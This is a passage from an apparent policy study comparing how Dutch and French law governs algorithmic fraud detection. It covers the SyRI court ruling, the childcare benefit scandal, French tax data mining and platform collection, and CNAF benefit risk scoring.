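Section 65 allowed the minister to process data in SyRI but left the kinds of data to a decree. The Council of State reviewed the government's draft decree in *Advies Raad van State inzake het ontwerpbesluit houdende regels voor fraudeaanpak* (Staatscourant, 2014). The draft listed 17 categories of data, including tax, debts, housing, education, pensions, fines and civic integration. The Council could hardly think of any personal data outside the list, and suspected that the ministry had written it to leave itself as much room as possible. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, replied that excluding data in advance was undesirable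 because projects could have different themes. The Council also asked whether people should be told about a risk report once an investigation was over. Asscher refused, because notifying everyone would take too much effort and would help calculating citizens adapt their behaviour.

The SyRI decree departed from what parliament had approved. While the bill was before parliament, the government assured members that SyRI would not use special personal data, a legal category that includes health and criminal records. The Council of State later found several kinds of such data in the draft decree. Asscher narrowed the wording on health insurance and return to work, but he said the earlier assurance was not entirely correct and confirmed that partners could process criminal data. The *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (Staatsblad, 2014) then added the rules to the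 SUWI Decree as Chapter 5a.

SyRI had therefore received more outside advice than Robodebt did, and the advice was public. It still does not quite pass the test for prior scrutiny. The Council of State and the data protection authority gave opinions on legal texts, while the labour inspectorate validated the risk model, and the agencies had used earlier versions for years. The provisions that the court later described limited how long the minister could keep data and reports, but included no expiry clause for the power itself.

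### The case before the Hague court

At the end of 2016 a coalition of civil society groups asked the ministry for documents about SyRI. The ministry released some but withheld its audit reports and privacy assessments. In March 2018 the groups took the State to court. The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists led the claim, together with two privacy organisations, an association of psychotherapists, a national council of benefit clients and two well-known authors. The trade union federation FNV joined them, and Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent the court an opinion supporting them.

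The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that secretly profiled whole neighbourhoods without any suspicion against the residents. They wanted the court to set the legislation aside, make the State disclose the models it had used in Eindhoven and Capelle, and have all the data destroyed. The State answered that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts the government already held. It refused to reveal the model, saying fraudsters could then adjust their behaviour.

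The judges agreed with the State on several points. They accepted that fighting fraud served the country's economic wellbeing, and the claimants did not dispute estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and at least half a billion euros in welfare fraud. The judges did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI would be effective, so the projects' poor results did not decide the case. They found the purpose stated in the Act specific enough after the minister's 2013 changes. They did not object in principle to risk profiles, or to using them only in poor districts.

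The court rejected the legislation because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The legislation contained no information about which facts pointed to fraud, what type of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. The judges could not establish whether the State had accurately described the model as a simple decision tree. The subject of a risk report would have had no way to contest it. The court was also concerned that such a model could unintentionally discriminate by treating a low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The analysts' check for false alarms did not solve the problem, because their selection method was also secret.

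The lack of notice made this worse. The government had to publish the start of a project in the Gazette, but few residents of Capelle or Haarlem would have read it. Municipalities could inform a neighbourhood using a model letter, but no rule required them to. Individuals could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but this was of little use to anyone who had no reason to suspect that one existed.

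The court also objected to the amount of data and the lack of an independent check on its use. Each partner had to consider whether a project needed the data it held, but no one had to consider whether it was necessary to combine all the files, even though combining them is what makes a system like SyRI intrusive. The steering group could not provide this check, because its advice was not binding and its members were not independent. The data protection authority supervised SyRI only in general terms and after the fact. The State had carried out one privacy assessment for the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR applied, and could not explain why it had not done one for each project when there were only five.

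The judges considered these faults together and held that the legislation did not strike the fair balance that Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. They called for either insight into the indicators and the model or further legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. A future law could presumably keep the model secret and meet that condition by giving an independent body access to it, but the court did not say how much access would be enough.

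The claimants had also argued that a risk report was itself an automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits. The court found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, but it did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because the legislation already breached the Convention. Under the later SCHUFA ruling, the answer would depend on how strongly the partners relied on a report, and perhaps on how much the analysts actually contributed in step 5. The court also did not decide whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to count as "law" under the Convention, which the Council of State had doubted in 2012.

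### What the existence of a law allowed the court to do

The court ruled on 5 February 2020 that section 65 and Chapter 5a had no binding effect. The ruling formally applied only to four of the organisations and the people whose interests they represent. But one of them, Privacy First, represents everyone in the Netherlands under its own statutes, so the restriction made little practical difference. The government did not appeal.

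The legislation helped the claimants in two ways. First, they could challenge SyRI as a whole without finding a person who had suffered a wrong decision. The Australian government could end the first Robodebt case by cancelling one debt, but a government cannot end a challenge to an Act by correcting one person's file. Second, the judges could assess everything the legislation permitted, not only what the ministry admitted to doing. They accepted the State's assurance that SyRI did not use deep learning, a technique in which software finds its own patterns in large amounts of data, but they took into account that the legislation would have allowed it.

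Without a specific law, the claimants could have made the simpler argument that the government had no power to run SyRI, but only if they had known about the system. They learned from the Act, the decree and the notices in the Gazette that SyRI existed, what kinds of data it used and where it operated. Blokker (2026) stresses the role of civil society organisations in raising awareness and bringing strategic lawsuits in the Netherlands, which they could hardly have done without a published text.

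The judgment did little for people whom SyRI had already flagged. The court dismissed the claim to have the data destroyed as too general, and told the claimants to apply to the administrative courts if they wanted to see the risk models. It did not order the ministry to trace or inform anyone. The legislation had been in force for six years by then.

### The childcare benefit risk model

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, so it has to find the claims that are too high. From 2013 its benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications. Officials checked the files with the highest scores by hand, but received no explanation of the scores. The office relied on its general powers to check claims, so there was no bill for the Council of State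 to examine and no public list of the data the model used.

*The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, describes dual nationality as one of the model's illegal risk characteristics. The data protection authority's report, published in July 2020, distinguished three practices. The benefits office had kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file although it no longer needed it, and still held this information on about 1.4 million people in May 2018. It had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator in the risk model, and it had used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority found all three practices unlawful and the last two also discriminatory. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, and a further €3.7 million in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. One part of the state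 paid both fines to another, so their deterrent effect was probably modest.

The risk model caused only part of the scandal. It influenced which files officials opened, but other families came under suspicion because a special fraud team investigated their childcare agency. The tax administration then ruined many families by interpreting the benefits legislation to mean that parents who could not prove a small part of the costs, or had missed a signature, must repay the entire year's benefit. The highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. A fairer risk model would only have changed which parents faced this harsh procedure. An Act of parliament, or at least the way officials and judges read it, therefore contributed to the harm.

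People outside the tax administration, rather than its own checks, exposed the fault. A lawyer for a group of parents who had lost their benefit in 2014 kept pressing for documents, and the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, together with two members of parliament, uncovered much of the rest. As in Robodebt, there had been an internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, advised her superiors that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice, and the public learned of her memo only in 2020.

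Lighthouse Reports put the number of harmed parents at more than 20,000. The government has since recognised more than 40,000, each of whom receives at least €30,000. Parents with greater losses can claim additional damages. According to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), officials have completed nearly all the individual assessments and applications for help with debts. The work on additional damages is far from finished, and Palmen, now the state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, wants every entitled parent to have an offer by the end of 2027.

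Parents can claim these damages in two ways, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They can enter their losses on a government website and may receive an offer after a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions. Four out of five choose the foundation. It completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the target, Palmen told parliament, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). By October the government no longer expected to finish on time, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

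The legal framework is also still changing. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that sets out the steps, deadlines and support for parents more clearly (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). On 25 November the Hague court published a ruling that the State is liable for the harm a wronged parent's children suffered. A week later, three members of parliament put questions to Palmen about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). If higher courts follow it, other children may also bring claims. Correcting the error has taken more than twelve years so far, measured from the decisions of 2014, compared with about five for the Robodebt refunds.

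A specific law might have prevented some of this, because the data protection authority would have had a chance to object before launch. But a law like section 65 would probably not have exposed the use of nationality. The SyRI decree listed only categories of data, and the ministry kept the indicators secret, so the model could have included an indicator for foreign nationality without the public knowing. The 17 categories included civic integration data, which mostly concern immigrants, and no outsider could tell whether the model used them.

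### Data sharing after the judgment

The ruling did not end data-driven investigations of poor neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch radio programme Argos obtained plans showing that the steering group behind SyRI had continued to run such projects in dozens of places, including Overvecht in Utrecht. The projects treated it as a sign of risk if a woman on welfare gave birth without a partner at home, or if someone's partner lived in another country. The benefits office also used its childcare risk model to flag addresses for these projects. The authorities singled out an apartment building in Zaandam, where a mother of three described how inspectors went through the family's laundry and asked whether her husband was having an affair. After the journalists presented their findings, the minister, Carola Schouten, announced an external review.

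The organisations that had won the case regarded this as SyRI under another name. The government had some legal room for it, because the court had struck down only the provisions specific to SyRI. The ruling did not stop agencies from combining files under section 64 of the SUWI Act, the general basis for sharing data to combat fraud, which remained in force.

Meanwhile the government was preparing a wider framework bill on data processing by partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS). Appelman and colleagues considered the bill arguably more invasive than SyRI. The Council of State (Raad van State) called it an important improvement on current practice in its *Verzoek om voorlichting met betrekking tot het wetsvoorstel Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2021). The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, since the Council was comparing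 the bill with the way the partnerships already exchanged data.

Parliament examined this bill far more closely than it had examined SyRI. The upper house asked the Council of State for advice in July 2021 and approved the bill only on 18 June 2024. In between, the data protection authority and the national human rights institute gave their views, the government changed the text, and the Council concluded that the changes largely met its requirements (Privacy-Web, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*). The Staatsblad published the Act in 2024 (*Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*), and it has been in force since 1 March 2025 (Staatsblad, 2025).

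The WGS covers four existing partnerships in care and security that deal with matters such as organised crime, money laundering and people with complex problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It does not replace SyRI, as the steering group for welfare fraud is not among these partnerships. However, its safeguards address some of the faults the Hague court found. People receive a notification when the organisations exchange their data, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. Each partnership must also undergo privacy audits and have a committee that advises on whether its data processing is lawful. The trade union FNV and the national client council, both of which took part in the SyRI case, still fear that the Act will lead to another childcare benefit scandal.

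Parliament also kept more control over adding partnerships and members. An amending Act, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024), guarantees its involvement when the government wants to add a partnership. Under the bill that the Council of State reviewed (Staatscourant, 2023), a minister could act alone in arranging a new partnership's data processing only in urgent situations. Adding a member to either of two existing partnerships requires a decree that the government must submit to parliament before it takes effect. For SyRI, a ministerial order had been enough to add another agency.

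## French tax fraud detection: a ministerial order and a time-limited law

Since 2014, France's tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), has searched state databases for suspicious files under a published ministerial order. Since 2021 it has also been able to collect posts from online platforms under Article 154 of the Finance Act for 2020, which Parliament passed as a three-year trial. The DGFiP uses both tools to choose whom to audit, and the CNIL, the data protection authority, gave opinions on both, so they are easier to compare than SyRI and the Dutch childcare benefit model, which served different agencies and different benefits.

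### Data mining under a ministerial order

The database tool is called Ciblage de la fraude et valorisation des requêtes (CFVR), roughly "fraud targeting and better use of queries". The DGFiP began the project in July 2013, and an order of 21 February 2014 gave it a legal basis. The project was completed in 2023 at a cost of €34.5 million, according to Leduc (2024), *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal*, a review for the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale (the lower house of parliament).

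The DGFiP finds files to audit in three ways. Computers compare its databases, investigators gather outside intelligence, and staff report facts they come across in their work. CFVR belongs to the first. It produces an alert about a taxpayer, and an inspector then carries out the audit. The alerts come from several techniques:

- Tax specialists write fixed rules, based on earlier audits, that pick out errors and inconsistencies in a file.
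- Supervised models learn from the results of past audits which characteristics tend to accompany fraud.
- Unsupervised models group similar taxpayers and flag those who stand out or whose behaviour changes abruptly.
- Network analysis looks for taxpayers with links to known fraudsters. For companies, an algorithm converts these links into a risk score, which the DGFiP uses only when it has found some other risk.

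A separate program matches data from outside sources to taxpayers when the data arrive without a tax number. It uses approximate matching when ordinary matching by name and civil status fails. This presumably recovers a lot of useful information, but a wrong match would put one person's income or assets in another person's file.

CFVR legally launched in 2014 to detect fraudulent claims for VAT refunds by businesses, and the minister then extended it step by step. An order of July 2015 added business taxpayers in general and individuals with links to a company. An order of August 2017 let the DGFiP try the tool on private individuals, and another in November 2019 made that permanent. The CNIL, an outside body, gave written opinions on the drafts of the 2014 and 2015 orders before the minister signed them. But like the Dutch Council of State with SyRI, it was commenting on a legal text, which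 describes the system's data and purpose but not its rules and models.

Parliament had no vote on the change from trial to permanent use. The ministry made the change on 12 November 2019, while Parliament was debating whether to let the same ministry collect posts from social networks for three years.

In 2018 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, considered a law that lets public bodies make individual decisions solely by algorithm. It held that they may not use algorithms that revise their own rules for such decisions, because the official in charge could no longer check and explain those rules. CFVR uses machine learning, but the ban probably does not apply to it because it selects files for inspectors and does not set anyone's tax.

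### Results and transparency

The government's plan for the DGFiP set a target for artificial intelligence to select 50% of audits in 2023–2027. In *Rapport d'information sur les moyens de la direction générale des finances publiques*, another review for the finance committee, Feld (2026) reports that the administration has exceeded that target, and she wants 50% to become a ceiling. She found that data mining produces results five times lower than selection by officials and works poorly for some taxes. At that ratio, if each method supplied half of the audits, data mining would bring in about a sixth of the money.

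Officials who pick their own cases may well choose large companies and complicated schemes, where one audit can bring in a great deal, so the ratio does not mean that the models select cases badly. According to Feld, comparing databases helped the DGFiP deal with large numbers of easily identified irregularities but was ineffective against complex fraud. A fairer test would compare data mining with officials' own choices for the same kind of taxpayer and count the hours each audit took.

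The DGFiP's overall figures are poor, but they do not isolate the effect of the software either. Between 2015 and 2024, the tax the administration collected rose by 44%, while the total result of audits fell from €21.2 billion to €20.1 billion, before recovering slightly to €20.7 billion in 2025. Audit results fell from 4.3% to 2.8% of tax revenue. On-site audits brought in €9.7 billion, down from €12.1 billion a decade earlier. Over the same period, the number of audit staff fell by almost 20% and the number of in-depth audits of individuals halved.

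The DGFiP disputes this reading. It changed its method of counting in 2019, and the early years include money from a temporary scheme for people who declared hidden foreign assets. Without that scheme, audit results rose by 8.1% between 2015 and 2024, but prices rose by 19.7%, so results fell in real terms even on the administration's preferred figures. The DGFiP also argues that better advice to taxpayers and the deterrent effect of its work have reduced the need for corrections. Feld is unconvinced, because the administration imposed far fewer penalties and gave up random audits.

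Random audits would be important for judging CFVR. If inspectors audit only files that a model or a colleague has flagged, they learn how often the flags were right, but not how much fraud the flags missed. Auditing a few thousand taxpayers chosen at random would give an estimate of the missed fraud and provide training data not shaped by past suspicions. Feld recommends bringing back random audits, mainly to measure the gap between tax owed and tax paid.

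Charlotte Leduc raised a related problem two years earlier. The supervised models train on past audits, so she called for particular care to avoid bias. Suppose that one in ten restaurants and one in ten consultancies evade tax, and that inspectors have audited 500 of 1,000 restaurants but only 50 of 1,000 consultancies. They would have found about 50 dishonest restaurants and five dishonest consultancies. A model that treated every unaudited business as honest would then rate restaurants as ten times as risky as consultancies, although both evade tax at the same rate. The DGFiP's data scientists may well correct for this, but outsiders cannot check.

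Leduc proposed an independent commission of trade unions, elected representatives and the CNIL. The DGFiP would regularly have to show this commission that its tools are unbiased. She also asked for a full evaluation of the costs since 2014 and the financial results, tax by tax, which ten years of ministerial orders had not required. Both deputies oppose the staff cuts that the DGFiP has justified partly by data mining, so they had a political reason to look for weak results. But the administration could have answered them more easily if it had published a thorough evaluation.

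### Why platform data went to Parliament

By 2018 the ministry also wanted to use public posts on social networks and online marketplaces. These can point to undeclared businesses, and photographs can suggest that people who pay less French tax because they claim to live abroad in fact live in France. The ministry asked the CNIL for its view and put an article into the budget bill for 2020. The article, number 9 in the draft sent to the CNIL and 57 in the bill, became Article 154 of the Act.

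The CNIL thought the plan differed in kind from anything it had seen before, including CFVR. Its *Délibération n° 2019-114 du 12 septembre 2019* (2019), published that October, described a reversal of the administration's working method. Officials would first collect data on everyone who posts publicly on the platforms and then analyse it to find grounds for suspicion, whereas they normally begin with a suspicion and then look for data about the person. The Ministère de l'Action et des Comptes publics called the collection "targeted" in a press release the same month, *PLF 2020* (2019), and compared it with British and American practice.

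The CNIL also worried that people might stop expressing themselves freely if they knew the tax office was reading their posts. Its concerns extended to public posts, because users can correct or delete what they publish but lose this control once an agency has copied it. The CNIL concluded that it was for the legislature to decide whether such a system was desirable and to set the rules.

In the Assemblée nationale, Philippe Latombe of MoDem, a centrist party allied with the government, asked the minister for public accounts, Gérald Darmanin, how he would reconcile the plan with fundamental freedoms (*Usage de données personnelles par l'administration fiscale*). Darmanin replied that the CNIL had made the legislature's approval a condition. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is the highest administrative court, had thought a regulation would be enough. Darmanin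 said he had sided with the CNIL.

Darmanin overstated the CNIL's support when he said it had "authorised" the measure. The data protection authority had expressed reservations about the measure's effectiveness, feasibility and scope, and, as Latombe pointed out, its opinions do not bind the government. The minister could therefore legally have followed the Conseil d'État, issued a decree and accepted a public quarrel with the CNIL. He seems to have chosen legislation because the CNIL, an independent body, had said in advance that it would object strongly to a mere ministerial order.

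### What the CNIL and the deputies changed

The ministry had sent the draft to the CNIL as an urgent request on 28 August 2019, and the CNIL answered fifteen days later. It strongly regretted the haste and complained that it had not received the information justifying the three-year period or the list of offences. Even so, its opinion set out specific faults for deputies before the debate began, and the final text dealt with most of them.

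| What the CNIL asked for or questioned | What Parliament passed |
|---|---|
| Why search for people who had ignored a formal demand for a tax return, when the administration already knew about them? | Parliament kept this ground |
| A narrower list of tax and customs offences | A narrower list |
| Fewer kinds of platform | All platforms that connect users to sell goods, provide services or share content |
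| Only posts by users about themselves | Only content that users have manifestly made public |
| An explicit ban on facial recognition | A ban |
| Immediate deletion of irrelevant data | Deletion within 5 days if the data are sensitive or clearly unrelated, and within 30 days if they are of no use as evidence |
| A report to Parliament and the CNIL after the learning phase | A first evaluation at least 18 months before the end |

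The draft had allowed the administration to keep all data for up to a year. The final text allows this only for data that could help to prove an offence, which the administration may keep longer if a case is under way.

The law committee of the Assemblée nationale also took up the article, although budget bills normally go to the finance committee. The committee's report called this referral unprecedented in its subject. Latombe, the deputy who had questioned the minister, wrote the report and led the committee's scrutiny.

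Deputies argued mostly over the list of offences and the timing of the evaluation. The Socialist group proposed in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-2168* to remove minor customs offences and general breaches of indirect tax rules from the list, and to include false returns only when they arise from a breach of the tax residence rules. The Act contains exactly these limits.

Latombe proposed an annual evaluation, delivered with each budget bill. The law committee adopted his amendment (Latombe, 2019, *Amendement n° II-CL85*). His identical amendment on the floor of the house (Latombe, 2019, *Amendement n° II-2343*) fell without a vote, which usually happens when deputies have just adopted another amendment to the same passage.

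The government's own majority had a competing version, set out in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-2568*, with a first evaluation 18 months before the end of the trial and a final report at least six months before the end. Its supporters explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° II-CF1376* that the trial would begin with a learning phase, in which a self-learning algorithm would derive indicators of fraud from anonymised data, and they wanted Parliament to assess that phase separately. The majority's timetable became law. It is reasonable even though it produces two reports instead of three or more, because both arrive while deputies can still decide what to do next.

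The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 377* objected that the article left the safeguards to a decree and that its only restraint was the word "trial". It argued that no experiment was needed to show that the system infringed individual freedoms.

One speaker in the law committee also objected that a budget bill is by nature a poor place for a thorough examination of effects on rights and freedoms, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the debate. A French budget bill has to pass by the end of the year and contains hundreds of articles. This one had more than 280, so members had to divide their time between the article on social networks and those on taxes and spending. The CNIL's fifteen days were probably a result of the same calendar. Even so, the article received a committee report, a public opinion from the CNIL and several rounds of amendments, whereas the Dutch parliament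 passed the SyRI provisions in an ordinary bill without any debate. The type of bill evidently mattered less than whether any member wanted to examine the provisions.

### The ruling of the Conseil constitutionnel

Members of both houses then referred the Act to the Conseil constitutionnel, which ruled on 27 December 2019, the day before the Act became law. Its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2019-796 DC du 27 décembre 2019* (2019) explains the reasoning.

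The challengers argued that Article 154 had no place in a budget bill. French law bars provisions unrelated to the budget from such bills, and in the same decision the judges struck out fourteen others on this ground. They kept Article 154 because it gave the administration a new means of collecting tax. The objection that a budget bill is a poor forum for debate therefore had no legal force for tax provisions.

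On the substance, the judges found that the system interfered with privacy even though people had published the data themselves, because the administration could gather large volumes indiscriminately, combine them and look for correlations. They also found that it could deter people from using the platforms. To decide whether the interference was proportionate, they went through the safeguards in the text:

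- The administration may look only for listed offences, most of which the internet makes possible or easier.
- It may collect only content that is open to anyone, which excludes pages behind a password or a registration.
- It may not use sensitive data, such as those on health, religion or political opinions, except to find and delete them.
- Only specially authorised officials of a certain rank may run the system.
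- No tax, customs or criminal proceedings may begin until an official has assessed the person's situation individually.
- People keep their rights to see and correct their data, but may not object to the processing.

The judges removed the ground for data collection that the CNIL had questioned and Parliament had kept, but approved the rest of the scheme. That ground was failure to file a tax return after a formal demand. The administration already knows about the offence in such cases, so the judges found that mass collection of personal data to detect it would be disproportionate.

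The judges removed only a small part of the law, but they could have gone further. In 2014 they struck down a national register of consumer loans because it held detailed data about many people and too many bank employees could have consulted it. Like SyRI's claimants, the challengers had a legal text to contest, but they did not have to wait for years of use or find someone the system had harmed. CFVR received no equivalent review because the Conseil constitutionnel examines Acts, while an order can be challenged only before the administrative courts.

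The decision also gave the expiry date some legal weight. The French constitution allows laws to include experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration", a device Parliament later used for algorithmic video surveillance too. The judges said that when the three years ended, the legislature would have to draw conclusions from the evaluation, especially about how effective the system had been against fraud. They added that they could then review the system's constitutionality again, which an earlier ruling that a provision is constitutional would normally prevent.

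### From the decree to a wider trial

The trial could not begin until the government had issued a decree with the details. The CNIL examined the draft in its *Délibération n° 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* (2021), and the government issued the decree on 11 February 2021, more than thirteen months after the Act. Actu-Juridique (2021), a legal journal, described the decree as the text needed to start the three-year trial. If the trial started on that date, it would end in February 2024, with the first evaluation due by August 2022 and the final report by August 2023.

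The DGFiP's *Document de présentation du traitement de données à caractère personnel*, a notice to the public, describes how the collection works now:

1. In a learning phase, staff take the names of companies or individuals from CFVR and find their accounts on the platforms. They use the content of those pages to develop search tools and indicators, such as keywords that reveal a business activity.
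2. In the operating phase, the tools collect pages that match the indicators. For tax residence they start from a person whom the administration already suspects, and look for places in France in that person's posts.
3. The administration deletes sensitive data and everything that did not match an indicator within five working days. It transfers the rest to CFVR.
4. If there are signs of an offence, it passes the information to the local audit service.
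5. CFVR keeps the transferred data for 30 days if they prove useless, for a year if they may help to establish an offence, and otherwise until the end of any proceedings.

Steps 1 and 3 connect the two routes, because CFVR supplies names to the tool that Parliament authorised and receives the results. The Act governs what the administration may collect and how long it may keep it, even after the transfer. Ministerial orders govern the database tool that compares the posts with the other data the state holds on a taxpayer. A deputy who read only the Act would therefore learn only part of how a photograph leads to an audit.

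The decree removed a right that the Act had left in place. The Conseil constitutionnel noted that the 1978 data protection law would apply except for the right to object. According to DGDDI's *COSEDO* (2024), the notice for the customs administration's version of the tool, the decree also excludes the right to be informed, and the DGFiP's notice contains the same exclusion. Informing millions of users individually would be impractical, and the EU's data protection regulation allows exceptions. But Parliament never voted on this exclusion, and the CNIL had said in 2019 that it would watch the point particularly closely. The SyRI decree had similarly departed from what ministers told parliament.

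Results from the first years were modest. Leduc reported that the search for undeclared businesses was often unproductive, because audits showed that the businesses existed officially and had only failed to file returns. The administration could have found many of them by comparing its business register with its list of tax returns. She also noted that the ban on pages behind a login limited what the administration could use.

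Parliament did not wait for the power to lapse. At the end of December 2023, about six weeks before three years had passed since the decree, it amended the system in Article 112 of the *LOI no 2023-1322 du 29 décembre 2023 de finances pour 2024* (2023), again a budget Act. Leduc describes the result as a second trial. It widened the tool in two ways:

- The administration may collect content from platforms that require an account, and may open one for this purpose.
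- The DGFiP may also look for businesses that declare too little revenue, in addition to undeclared businesses and false tax residence.

The first change removed one of the safeguards that the Conseil constitutionnel had relied on in 2019, the exclusion of content behind a password or a registration. The CNIL had also understood the original draft to rule out accounts that the administration created for the purpose. The second change moved the tool closer to ordinary tax control. A café's under-reporting of its takings may have nothing to do with the internet, but its online page may show how busy it is.

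One argument for the change is that most social networks now show little to visitors who have not logged in, so a trial without accounts could never have tested the idea properly. Users must still have made the content manifestly public, and a post that anyone with a free account can read is not very private. The DGFiP also excludes posts in which someone else has tagged a person, and does not collect from dating or health applications.

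Still, the expiry clause did not work as its supporters might have hoped. The weak results became a reason to give the tool more data, although Parliament could have ended the trial or confined it to tax residence, where the DGFiP has fewer other sources. The clause did force the ministry to return to Parliament with a text that others could read and challenge, whereas the ministry needed only an order to make the CFVR trial on private individuals permanent.

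The rules for the wider collection followed a year later, in a decree of 31 December 2024. Customs uses the system mainly against the illegal online sale of tobacco, and sends the results to its own data-mining tool. The public notices of both administrations describe the tool as an active power and refer to the Act as amended in 2023. Neither mentions when the trial ends, so readers must look it up in the amended article. The big anti-fraud law of 2026 was an obvious opportunity to make the collection permanent, but its chapters on detecting and investigating fraud do not mention it.

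### The anti-fraud law of June 2026

The Sénat, the upper house, adopted the final text on 11 May 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les fraudes*, 2026). The Conseil constitutionnel issued its ruling on 18 June, and the president signed the law a week later as the *LOI no 2026-534 du 25 juin 2026* (2026). The 58 articles of its first title, on detecting tax and benefit fraud, expand the data that officials can use but contain no rules on algorithms or risk scores, so CFVR still rests on ministerial orders.

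Article 3 gives staff of the social security funds direct access to tax data on life insurance and similar investment contracts, property transfers and company documents. These funds include the family benefit funds, which score their own claimants for risk. Staff must be individually authorised, and a decree will set out how the funds log each search. Under Article 2, an agency can query the tax administration's file to check whether a bank account belongs to the person claiming a benefit, but the system may return only a yes or a no. Legislators can write this kind of safeguard without understanding any code, because it limits what comes out of the system.

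Two other provisions come closer to regulating the use of statistics. Article 21 allows health insurers to process data on their customers' treatment, but not for commercial purposes, pricing, risk assessment or customer segmentation. Article 45 lets inspectors of vocational training calculate what a provider must repay by extrapolating from a sample of its files. Australia's Robodebt had no such legal basis for its estimates. A training company with many similar files is better placed to contest an extrapolation than a benefit claimant without old payslips, though the method can produce a wrong figure if the sample is small or unrepresentative.

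Article 16, on evaluation, requires the finance minister to set up a system to estimate how much tax, benefit and customs fraud costs the public finances and how this changes over time. The results must go to Parliament by 30 June each year and be made public, with a detailed description of the methods. An advisory body on taxes and social contributions, the Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires, may recommend improvements.

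This covers the scale of fraud but not how well the detection tools work. The minister could comply without disclosing how many people CFVR flagged or how many of them had done nothing wrong. Still, a credible estimate of total fraud would help in judging CFVR by showing roughly how much the audits miss. But Parliament gave the task no extra money, and Feld reported a month later that the DGFiP had repeatedly postponed its estimates because its statistical service lacked resources. She recommends funding a complete estimate, tax by tax, by 2028.

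The Conseil constitutionnel struck out Articles 10, 12 and 32 in full. It also removed a provision that Article 21 would have added to the social security code, on exchanging data between the public health insurance funds and private top-up insurers. The official text prints only a note in place of each. A surviving clause still requires a decree to define the role and security duties of an "intermediary" for these data exchanges, although the article that introduced the intermediary no longer exists.

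## Risk scoring of French family benefit claimants

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) runs France's family benefits. Its 101 local funds (CAFs) pay child benefit, housing aid, the minimum income (RSA), an in-work benefit and a disability allowance to 13.8 million households, which include 32 million people, nearly half the population. Each month a statistical model scores every household's risk of overpayment, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. CNAF introduced this scoring by its own decision, whereas the tax administration's data mining at least rests on published ministerial orders. The organisations that challenged the scoring in court in 2024 could identify CNAF's decision only from scattered documents.

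### How the model produces a score

CAF staff check 6,000 randomly selected files a year to estimate how many errors the payments contain. CNAF's statisticians built the current model from 12,000 of these files, covering October 2021 to March 2023, according to its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). They looked for characteristics associated with an overpayment that totalled at least €600 and had lasted at least six months. Of the sampled files, 18% had such an overpayment.

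Random selection avoids the problem Charlotte Leduc raised about the tax models, which are trained on audits that officials began on suspicion. France's national audit court also examines whether the sample is representative. CNAF then leaves the model unchanged for several years, so a group cannot look riskier merely because inspectors visit it more often.

The statisticians used logistic regression, a method in which each characteristic of a household multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, the odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. A ratio above 1 raises the score and one below 1 lowers it. Suppose a household starts at 10%, an invented figure. One partner then stops working (a ratio of 1.3), the household's benefits rise to between €200 and €1,400 a month (1.8), and they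 now include an in-work benefit of €150 to €250 (2.0). Together these changes multiply the odds by 4.68, which raises the probability to about 34%.

Since March 2025 the CAFs have filled in claimants' quarterly income declarations in advance, using data from employers and other agencies, which should remove many mistakes. CNAF therefore currently uses two sets of ratios, one with 17 factors for the months before this change and one with 11 for the months after it. The final score weights the two by the number of months each covers. CNAF will stop using the older set in March 2027.

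The model searches only for overpayments, although claimants often receive too little. CNAF justifies this with its estimate that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with only 10% of underpayments. Inspectors correct both kinds of error when they open a file, and a quarter of the total amount corrected in CAF checks goes to claimants.

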